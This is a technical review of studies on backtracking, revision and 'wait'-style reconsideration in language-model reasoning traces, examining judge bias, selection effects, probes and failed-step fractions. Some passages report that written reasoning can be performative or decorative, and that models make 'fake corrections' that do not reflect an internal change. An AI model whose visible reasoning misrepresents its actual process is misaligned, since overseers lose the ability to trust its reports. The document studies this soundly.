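Revision is the only one of the three with a clearly positive lift in every column. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20 to 33 points. The estimate uses the 132 problems on which some but not all of the eight traces contained a revision. A similar comparison on visual mathematics problems gave +15.3 points for a reasoning model and +6.2 for an ordinary one.

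The estimate rises here when the question is held fixed, as it did for d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics traces. The lift was 16.5 points for all text reasoning models pooled and 26.7 points for Qwen3-4B on the same question, although the two figures also cover different sets of models and benchmarks.

In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the same adjustment removes the accuracy gap between traces that acknowledge uncertainty and those that don't. Hedging in this version seems to indicate that the question is hard, but it barely predicts which of the eight traces is right. In the ordinary version, hedged traces were still 9 points less accurate than others on the same question. Hypothesis testing has little association with accuracy in any column. The three behaviours often appear together. A trace with one of them has each of the others 58% to 80% of the time, so their separate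 lifts are partly measured on the same traces.

In one experiment, the team instructed the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points on MATH-500 and 12.1 points on a set of mathematics exam questions. This suggests that hedging itself may do harm, but the instruction also changed other things about the traces, so the result is weaker evidence about the hedges models produce unprompted.

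The pattern also appears in stronger models. Across 1,386 responses from seven frontier models to the science questions in GPQA Diamond, revision had a lift of +14.1 points, hypothesis testing −2.5, and acknowledging uncertainty −23.2. These figures pool the questions and cover only the visible responses, not any hidden reasoning.

### A judge that knew the answer

GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so hindsight bias could have raised the lift of revision. Suppose a model produces 100 right traces and 100 wrong ones, and 60 of each contain a revision. A judge without the answer would label 60 of each, and the lift would be zero. A judge with the answer might label all 60 in the right traces but only 40 in the wrong ones, because a revision that doesn't lead to the right answer looks less like a correction. Traces with the label would then be 60% accurate and traces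 without it 40%, so giving the judge the answer would by itself create a lift of 20 points.

Another label suggests that something like this happened. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a trace's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. A wrong trace can meet that standard if its reasoning is weak and it expresses uncertainty. Of the wrong text traces, 31% expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4o rated the confidence appropriate in only 0.6%, compared with 85% of the right ones. Of the traces given this label, 99.6% had correct answers, which is hard to explain unless GPT-4o was partly grading the answer.

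The team counters that the label was also rare when flawed reasoning led to a right answer, appearing in only 3.4% of such cases for text models. This shows that the reasoning affected the judge's labels, but the answer may also have affected them. A judge that required both good reasoning and a right answer would produce the same figures.

Revision leaves less room for interpretation because a phrase such as "that's not correct" is easy to spot. GPT-4o found revisions in 46.6% of correct traces from text reasoning models and 29.7% of incorrect ones. If the true rates were equal, it must have missed more than a third of the revisions in the incorrect traces. That bias is possible but would be large, so some of the positive lift is probably real.

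The team's reliability checks can't show how much knowing the right answer biased GPT-4o's labels. Three other judge models showed moderate to strong agreement with GPT-4o about revision, and a manual check of 120 traces agreed with it on 95% of decisions, but checkers who also know the right answer can have the same bias. The team also flipped labels at random as a test, but random flips can't reproduce an error that depends on whether the answer is right.

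The team also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict GPT-4o's labels for Qwen3-4B. For revision, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.755 on right traces and 0.582 on wrong ones. GPT-4o may have applied the label less consistently to wrong traces, but there were also only 238 of them to train the probe on. Relabelling the traces with a judge that does not see the answers would test the labels more directly.

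### After a mistake

The accuracy gap between traces with and without a revision was largest when the judge had found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference, a factual error or a skipped step. Among these 4,778 traces, those with a revision reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without. Nyandwi and colleagues take this to mean that revision matters mainly once something has gone wrong.

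This fits the rates at which models reached the right answer despite a failure. On MATH-500, reasoning models did so in 40.8% of cases and ordinary models in 17.8%. The order reversed on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, with 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for ordinary models. Ordinary models were also more accurate there overall, often because they skipped steps and still reached the right answer.

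The way the traces were selected probably inflates the 39-point gap. The comparison includes only traces in which the judge finds a failure. Wrong traces nearly always contain one, but a right trace is included only if the judge notices a mistake along the way, which is easier when the mistake is acknowledged in the text. Suppose there are 100 right traces and 100 wrong ones, and 30 in each group contain a revision, so that revision doesn't predict correctness. Suppose also that the judge finds a failure in every wrong trace, in 15 of the 30 right traces with a revision, and in 5 of the 70 right traces without one. Among the traces with a failure, 15 of the 45 with a revision are right (33%), compared with 5 of the 75 without one (7%), so selection alone produces a gap of about 26 points.

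The labels for lucky guesses, which counted as failures, are consistent with this. GPT-4o found revisions in 46% of the lucky guesses by text models, compared with 24% of the traces it labeled sound. Still, revision should help after a mistake, because a trace that makes a serious error and never revises it can reach the right answer only by luck or through a second error that cancels the first.

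A model can also correct a mistake and then reverse the correction. In one of the team's examples, a figure skater faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. Qwen3-4B correctly found that this leaves a quarter turn, but wrote that she ends up facing west. It then corrected the direction to east. Next it wrote, incorrectly, that "the solution says west". Its reasoning became confused, and its final answer was wrong. A yes-or-no label for revision treats this trace the same as one in which the model kept its correction.

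### How error rates change the lift

A simple model shows how the same ability to correct errors can produce a positive lift in one study and a negative lift in another. Suppose a share e of traces contain an error. The model notices the error and backtracks in a share b of those traces, and a share r of those backtracks lead to the right answer. Traces without an error end correctly and never backtrack, while errors that the model misses always lead to wrong answers. Then

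lift = r − (1 − e) / (1 − e·b).

The first term is the accuracy of traces that backtrack. The second is the accuracy of the rest, which are either clean or contain unnoticed errors. In the table, b stays at 60% and r at 70%, and only the model's error rate varies.

| Traces with an error | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a backtrack | Accuracy without | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 70% | 38% | +32 points |
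| 50% | 71% | 70% | 71% | −1 point |
| 20% | 88% | 70% | 91% | −21 points |

In every row, backtracking corrects 70% of the traces that use it and would otherwise fail. The lift still falls as model accuracy rises, because most of the traces that don't backtrack in a more accurate model had no error to fix.

This could explain part of what Nyandwi and colleagues found when they compared model sizes. For the Qwen3-VL family on visual mathematics problems, the lift of revision was +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters, +14.2 at 4 billion and +5.9 at 32 billion. Accuracy rose over the same range, from 72% to 83% for the reasoning versions and from 54% to 82% for the ordinary ones, so the larger models made fewer mistakes that a revision could correct.

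Part of the fall in lift comes from pooling the reasoning and ordinary versions at each size. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate and wrote 93% of the traces that contained a revision. That alone would create a lift of about 12 points, even if revision didn't predict accuracy within either version. At 32 billion parameters, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so pooling adds only about 1 point. Within each version, the lift therefore probably fell from about 18 points to 5.

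The negative results from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro need a different explanation, because their smallest model made many mistakes. A low r in the formula would produce such results. That model was right in 14% of the mathematics traces in which it changed approach, whereas the text models in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues were right in 71% of the traces with a revision. The tasks and labels differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference is in the direction a low r would produce. A model with little training in long reasoning and a tight token limit will often abandon one failed approach for another.

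In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, reasoning training also goes with more useful revisions. For text models, the pooled lift was +16.5 points in reasoning models and +5.5 in ordinary ones, and for image models it was +24.5 and +3.2. Training therefore seems to make a revision more likely to succeed, while size seems to reduce the benefit of revising because larger models are more accurate and have fewer errors to fix.

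### Presence and number in long traces

The result from Hassid and colleagues is also compatible with backtracking being useful. If each backtrack has a 70% chance of repairing the error that prompted it, a trace with one error ends correctly 70% of the time, but a trace with three separate errors does so only 34% of the time. The second trace contains more backtracks because the model made more errors, and it is more likely to be wrong even though each backtrack improved its chances.

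A yes-or-no label for whether a trace contains a backtrack loses most of its value in long traces, because almost all of them contain one. If a model backtracked at random, once every 2,000 tokens on average, about 31% of 750-token traces would contain a backtrack, compared with more than 99% of 10,000-token traces. At the lengths Hassid and colleagues recorded on competition problems, very few traces without a backtrack would be available for comparison.

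When a yes-or-no feature is used to sort right answers from wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of right traces that have the feature and the share of wrong traces that have it. In the data from Nyandwi and colleagues, revision reaches an AUROC of about 0.58 for text reasoning models, even with a judge that was given the answers. If 97% of right traces and 99% of wrong ones contained a backtrack, the AUROC would be 0.49. Even when nearly every trace has a backtrack, traces can still differ in where backtracks occur and whether several come close together.

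## Whether a written revision reflects a real change of answer

Counting keywords can't show whether a model kept or changed its answer after writing "wait." To find out, researchers have tracked the candidate answers through the trace and compared the text with the model's internal state.

### Following the candidate answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to find every line of a trace that states an answer to the question or is one trivial step away from one, such as reducing a fraction. A separate rule-based program checked whether each answer was correct. Human annotators reviewed 426 extracted answers from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them.

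The team calls the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection, and sorts reflections by the answers on either side.

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

One study collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

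The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. Suppose 100 traces each state six candidate answers, a first answer and five reflections. If 20 of the first answers are wrong and the model corrects 4 of them, fewer than 1% of the 500 reflections are corrective, yet the model has fixed a fifth of its errors. Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures for each model allow a fairer estimate. The last column shows how much the share of wrong answers fell between the first candidate answer and the final one, after subtracting right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

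| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
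| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

Some of these repairs may fix the format of an answer rather than its mathematics. The gains are largest on Olympiad Bench, where Magistral-Small improved by 8.6 points, compared with 0.4 on AIME 2024. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checking after an initial answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

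The method also ignores everything before the first candidate answer, which is most of the trace. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,600 after it. If the model dropped two failed approaches and corrected a sum before that answer, the method would count none of that as reflection. Nyandwi et al. counted revisions anywhere in the trace, so their finding that revision correlates with correct answers is compatible with this one. The useful revisions may mostly come before the first candidate answer. He et al., who also counted reflections anywhere in the trace, found effective ones most often in DeepSeek-R1's traces and in mathematics.

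### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues also measured the value of the later text by removing it. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The first answers in Qwen3-8B's full traces were 81.2% accurate, so the loss is close to what we would expect from the table. They then added a second small model that predicted from the question whether a correction would occur. If so, they let the reasoning continue to the third candidate answer. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

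These results conflict with those of Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), who found later reasoning more harmful. In *FoE*, they divided traces on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond into a first solution and later ones, and excluded cases in which both were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions repaired a wrong first one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and spoiled a right one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

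When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%, which suggests that later reasoning repaired more answers than it spoiled. But Jiang and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems and found that spoiling was almost three times as common as repair. The results may differ because a wrong later solution doesn't always become the final answer. The stopping experiment is the more direct evidence about final accuracy.

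### Training on traces with more reflection

Models learn more from traces that contain a lot of reflection, which is odd if reflection adds so little. Kang and colleagues studied this using traces that ended in a correct answer the model had stated more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second and so on up to its sixth, and had the original model write the final response from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, so the set with the longest traces covered only about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

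They then fine-tuned two ordinary chat models on each set. Models trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six reflections were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for a smaller share of the gain, 2.65 of 3.8 points. The team suggests that traces with more reflections show several ways to solve the same problem, but did not test this explanation.

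A second experiment varied the kind of reflection in the training data. For each of about 6,000 problems, the team had one trace with a correction and another with only confirmations of a right answer. They trained models on different mixes of the two, with the share of traces containing a correction ranging from 0% to 100%. The mix had no consistent effect on how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The rate stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model.

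Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points respectively, but increased the contribution of later text by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training can therefore make a model more accurate and fill its traces with rechecking without making the rechecking any better at finding errors.

### Confidence and the word "wait"

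*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same repetition beyond mathematics, in three 32-billion-parameter models tested on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it stated that answer about five to nine times. The count excludes guesses such as "maybe the answer is 5", so it misses tentative answers that the model discarded.

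A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" after a proposed answer is a good sign that the trace will continue but a poor sign that the answer will change. Such words followed 52% to 62% of the proposed answers that were not the last in their trace, and fewer than 2% of the last ones. At that rate, a model that states the same answer six times would write such a word about three times without changing its answer.

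Backtracking words such as "wait" have some connection to the model's internal state. Cheng and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then computed the average difference in internal activations between high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the activations at a proposal lowered the probability that a backtracking word would come next by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Lower internal confidence can therefore cause a model to write "wait", although the team cautions that models may not use this signal as strongly on their own.

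The effect of raising confidence depended on when it was done. Raising it after a non-final proposal removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Raising it from the start of the trace lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%. This drop is only about six traces out of 120, but the other two models also lost accuracy on the same problems. These results are consistent with backtracking being more useful before the first answer than after it.

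### Comparing the text with the internal state

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model is still undecided when its trace sounds undecided. They trained probes on internal activations to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b would eventually choose. (Other probes score whether an answer is correct.) They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and named an option only if the text pointed to one.

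On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's choice near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, however, the probe and the text reader improved at about the same pace. The team measures "performativity" as the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader become more accurate over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227.

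Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. In one, about the term "New World Order", the probe put over 90% on one option from the beginning, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the other, about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's top answer was initially the one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe.

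To see which kind is typical, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations as turning points. They then compared the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout with the rest. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 0.020 turning points per step in the high-confidence traces and 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

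The paper's abstract says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a twofold difference. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote a turning point about every 50 steps when the probe indicated high confidence throughout. The comparison also doesn't control for the question, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

A stricter test is whether a written turning point and an internal change happen at about the same time. The team looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading probability, then checked for turning points within the next ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration after such a change as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, where it reversed for gpt-oss-120b. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold. A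 turning point is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's answer changed.

### Checks and corrections that change nothing

A model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly altering the numbers in one step of a trace and asking for the answer immediately afterwards. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their score for a step is

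TTS = ½ (|a| + |b|),

where a and b are the changes in the probability of the model's original answer under the two conditions. They call steps with scores close to zero "decorative".

On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the team altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Changing the model's internal activations during such a step could make it use the check and recover. However, the share of low-scoring steps probably overstates how much of the text is useless, because the team asks for an answer straight after each step, so the score misses any influence the step has through later ones.

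Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal an earlier error. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In 32.4%, it edited the text but kept the same faulty logic, which they call fake correction. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving true corrections at about 5%. These revisions were prompted, so the rates may differ for those a model starts on its own. Still, a judge who labels revisions by their wording could easily count a fake correction as a real one.

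### Backtracking without words

Some models reason without writing anything, so their changes of answer can't be a habit of writing style. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied one such model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same block of layers many times before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read the answer it would give after each one.

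Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions and recorded its top answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one option was the top answer for at least three passes in a row, another was later the top answer for at least three in a row, and the model ended with the second. This happened in 32% of instances, and 52% of the backtracks ended at the right answer. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For a question about what starfish are classified as, for example, the top answer was first "fish" and then "echinoderm".

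Instances with a backtrack had 34% higher accuracy. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but the other figures suggest a relative increase. If instances with a backtrack were right about 52% of the time, a gap of 34 points would mean the rest were right 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative increase of 34% would mean the rest were right about 39% of the time, a gap of 13 points.

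That gap is between different questions, and backtracking might be more common on questions that have a tempting wrong option but are otherwise easy. It also comes from one small model and a synthetic test. Even so, the result shows that a model can usefully change its answer without writing "wait". If reasoning models that write traces do the same internally, some of their real revisions will not appear in the text.

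### Training on traces from other problems

The most sceptical position is that a trace can improve answers even if its content has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it explored, including dead ends. The researchers could therefore use a program to check every step of a trace, which is impossible when traces are in ordinary language.

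Researchers trained one model on correct traces and another on the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces swapped at random between problems. On mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% and the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on solutions alone. When the training mazes were of a different type, swapped traces had a much larger advantage on one unfamiliar type of maze, where the model trained on them solved 95.4% and the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1%. None of the traces from the models trained on swapped data were valid. Reinforcement learning then made all these models more accurate, but it lowered the share of valid traces among one model's correct solutions from 81% to 43%.

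This is a serious reason to doubt that a backtrack records what the model did. But Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude that valid traces don't reliably predict right answers, and their own counts are evidence against that. Across the five types of test maze, the two models trained on correct traces were right about 97% to 98% of the time when the trace was valid, and only 3% to 10% of the time when it was not. Part of this gap is true by definition, because the checker rejects a trace whose path differs from the final answer. Even so, an invalid trace was a strong sign of failure in these models. The swapped traces show that a model can do without meaningful steps, but they don't show that such steps carry no information when they are present.

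The result also weakened in a model that had already learned language. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same kind of task with the search steps written in English. On one unfamiliar type of maze, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on solutions alone, so only the correct traces helped. On another type, however, the model did worse with correct traces (53.4%) than with solutions alone (61.5%).

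## Abandoned branches and late clusters of revision

A slip that the model repairs in one line adds as much to a count of backtracks as a method that it pursues for a thousand words and then drops. The count also doesn't show where in the trace the backtracks fall. To capture these differences, researchers have tried measuring how much of a trace lies in abandoned attempts, when revisions occur, and whether they cluster.

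### Turning a trace into a graph

Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, redraw each trace as a graph. Each node is one distinct step, and an edge runs from each step to any step that uses something from it. Claude coloured failed attempts pink and all other steps blue. A new attempt branches off from the point where the model starts over, not from the failed attempt before it.

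Suppose a model has to count the ways to seat five people in a row so that Ann and Bob are not next to each other.

| Step | Text of the trace | Builds on | Failed attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem statement | – | No |
| 2 | If Ann takes an end seat, Bob has 3 seats to choose from: 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | If Ann takes an inner seat, I get 3 × 3 × 6 = 54. | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | That makes 90. But an inner seat has two neighbours, so this is wrong. Let me count another way. | 2, 3 | Yes |
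| 5 | With no restriction there are 120 orders. | 1 | No |
| 6 | Ann and Bob sit together in 2 × 24 = 48 of them. | 1 | No |
| 7 | 120 − 48 = 72. | 5, 6 | No |
| 8 | The final answer is 72. | 7 | No |

The failed-step fraction is

FSF = failed steps / all steps,

which is 3/8, or 0.375, in this trace. Step 2 counts as failed although its arithmetic is right, because the label depends on whether the model dropped the attempt and not on whether the step is correct. The instructions to Claude left some room here. They asked it to mark "failed attempts" without saying how far back an attempt reaches, so another labeller might leave step 2 blue and get 0.25.

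Feng and colleagues compared this fraction with the review ratio, the share of a trace's characters in review passages. The two measures can differ. If the model had found 72 immediately and then checked it three times, the review ratio would be high and the failed-step fraction would be zero.

### What the fraction predicts

The mathematics questions came from HARP, a collection of problems from American competitions. The team took 50 questions from each of six difficulty levels and used 16 traces per question, for a total of 4,800 traces per model. They added about 3,200 traces per model from GPQA Diamond. They subtracted each question's average before correlating a feature with correctness.

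A lower failed-step fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and less review were also associated with correct answers in most models, but less consistently, and the association with review was weak on the science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct, although a lower failed-step fraction was still better. This is consistent with how the two measures differ, since review includes both checks that confirm a good answer and floundering after a bad start.

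The pattern was clearest on the three hardest levels of HARP. On easier problems, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that the route matters less on easy problems because a model can solve them in many ways.

The failed-step fraction predicts correctness consistently across models, but it may still be a weak predictor in each one. If 1,600 traces remain after the team drops the questions a model always or never solves, a correlation of about 0.05 is statistically significant. The team describes the failed-step fraction as the driver behind the associations with length and review, but they tested each feature separately. To support that claim, they would need to put all three features into one statistical model and see whether length and review lost their predictive power.

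A low failed-step fraction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model that goes straight to a wrong answer has a fraction of zero. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which represents traces as trees, reports four common patterns in wrong responses. Some wrong responses explore too much, with many branches from one point or repeated thoughts within a step. Others explore too little, following a nearly unbranched path or jumping over several steps. The counts come from 100 wrong responses, so they don't show how often correct responses have the same patterns.

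Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, built similar trees for programming tasks and trained a classifier to predict whether DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had succeeded. Its accuracy reached 89%, which is less impressive given the base rates. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the simplest tasks in one of the three benchmarks, so labelling all its traces on those tasks correct would be 94% accurate. The classifier also used length, vocabulary and counts of backtracks alongside the shape of the tree, so its accuracy can't be credited to structure alone.

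### Who decides that a branch failed

Claude read each trace to the end before it coloured the steps, so the ending could affect which attempts it labelled as failed. Suppose the model in the seating example had reached both 90 and 72 and guessed between them. A labeller might then colour both attempts pink, which would raise the fraction from 3/8 to 6/8 even though the first attempt was the same. Traces with wrong answers probably end this way more often than traces with right ones, so part of the fraction's predictive power may come from how the trace ends and not from the branches abandoned along the way.

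A labeller that suspects the answer is wrong may also look harder for failures. Irrelevant information can sway a model acting as a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of summaries written by the same language model. When one summary was labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of traditional machine learning, the judges shifted between 29% and 51% of their probability toward the verdict the labels favoured. This experiment is only an analogy, since nobody has run the equivalent test on Claude's graphs.

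Feng and colleagues withheld the correct answers from Claude and didn't ask it whether steps were correct. Claude was also the weakest at mathematics of the models in one of their later experiments, which limits how often it could have spotted a stronger model's error. However, the human check they report covers the labels for review, not the labels for failed steps. A better test would show the labeller only the text up to the point where the model drops an attempt.

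Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, avoided relying on the labeller's judgement by using puzzles that a program can solve. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step into a standard form. A program then determined whether the correct solution was still reachable from each branch, regardless of how the trace continued.

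By this measure, abandoning a good branch had almost nothing to do with whether the final answer was right. Among traces of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high when the model dropped a branch that could still have succeeded. Abandonment mainly wasted text. In the median case, the model spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere. The model usually reached the answer anyway, by returning to the branch or by another path. Steps that didn't follow from what the model had already established, by contrast, were associated with 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer.

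Expert annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as premature abandonment of a branch or subgoal. Mislabelling on that scale would shrink any real association toward zero, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one. Some of the disagreement may be due to annotator error, since the text of a trace seldom shows whether a branch was still viable.

Li and colleagues also provide some support for the failed-step fraction. On all three tasks, traces that ran out of tokens spent a larger share of their text on branches that could not lead to a correct solution than traces that finished. When switch words such as "alternatively" were used to identify premature exits, half of the steps they flagged were in fact exits from these dead branches. A high failed-step fraction may therefore mean that the model kept entering bad branches and was right to leave them.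 Feng and colleagues separately deleted the failed text to test whether it causes further harm.

### Scoring severity and finding bursts

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied how revision is spread over a trace. They generated 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems, 30 from 2024 and 30 from 2025. They split each trace into lines and had the same model, with its reasoning mode off, label every line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. They used the model's confidence in the backtracking label, from 0 to 100, as a severity score.

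That score measures how clearly a line is a backtrack, which isn't quite the same as how much the model retracts. In samples, low-scoring lines were mostly ordinary calculation and checking, while high-scoring lines were mostly explicit reconsideration and contradiction. There were no human labels to test the scores against.

The two researchers used several cut-offs. Backtracks above 20, 30 or 40 can be called moderate, and those above 50 or 60 strong. A burst here means two or more successive backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before. The ranges in the table cover the different cut-offs.

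| | AIME 2024: right | AIME 2024: wrong | AIME 2025: right | AIME 2025: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a moderate backtrack | 93–96% | 99.8–99.9% | 94–96% | 99.8% |
| Traces with a strong backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Median start of the first moderate one, in words | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| Lines in the last twentieth that are moderate backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |
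| Moderate bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Share of moderate backtracks inside bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% | 76–79% | 91–92% |
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |

The presence of a moderate backtrack barely helps distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53. A strong backtrack does a little better, at 0.58 to 0.60. The late part of the trace looks more informative. In the last twentieth of AIME 2024 traces, a line was about five times as likely to be a moderate backtrack when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that isolated early repair is compatible with a correct answer, while persistent revision that clusters late is a sign of a wrong one.

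Some bursts reflect one long reconsideration instead of several separate reversals. In one of the paper's examples, a trace about powers modulo 17², the model writes in four consecutive lines that an equation has no solution, that this contradicts a theorem, that its first steps may contain a mistake, and that its expansion must be wrong. The lines score 60, 60, 70 and 60, so they count as four backtracks and form a burst. A reader would probably call them a single backtrack that took four lines to write.

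### Length and difficulty behind the bursts

Much of the difference in burst counts comes from trace length. On AIME 2024, wrong traces had about 2.5 times as many moderate bursts as right ones, but they were also 2.6 times as long. On AIME 2025, they had twice as many bursts and were 2.3 times as long. The comparison is rough because it uses average counts but median lengths, and counts don't reflect burst size, which also tends to be larger in wrong traces.

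Rezazadeh and Davoodi repeated the analysis on ten other combinations of model and question set, using two more models and adding GPQA Diamond and OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems. Wrong traces had more bursts in every combination, even when the permitted gap was 250 or 1,000 words instead of 500, but they were also always longer. With a cut-off of 20, the wrong-to-right ratio was smaller for bursts than for length in 11 of the 12 combinations, including the original two.

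For the same reason, the severity scores of single lines look more informative than they are. On AIME 2024, 55% of the lines scoring between 60 and 70 came from wrong traces. The paper compares this with a baseline of 26.8%, the share of *traces* that were wrong. But wrong traces are so much longer that they contain close to half of all the text, so severe lines come from them only slightly more often than chance would predict.

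Length can also make the first backtrack look earlier in right traces, because a trace that ends after 5,000 words can't have its first backtrack at 8,000. If strong backtracks arrived at the same constant rate in every trace, this effect alone would make the median first strong backtrack about a quarter earlier in right traces on AIME 2024. The observed medians are 2,500 words in right traces and 3,500 in wrong ones, a difference of 29%. For moderate backtracks, the effect would be under a tenth, but the observed difference is a third, so something else must contribute. Harder problems might need more setup before there is anything to revise.

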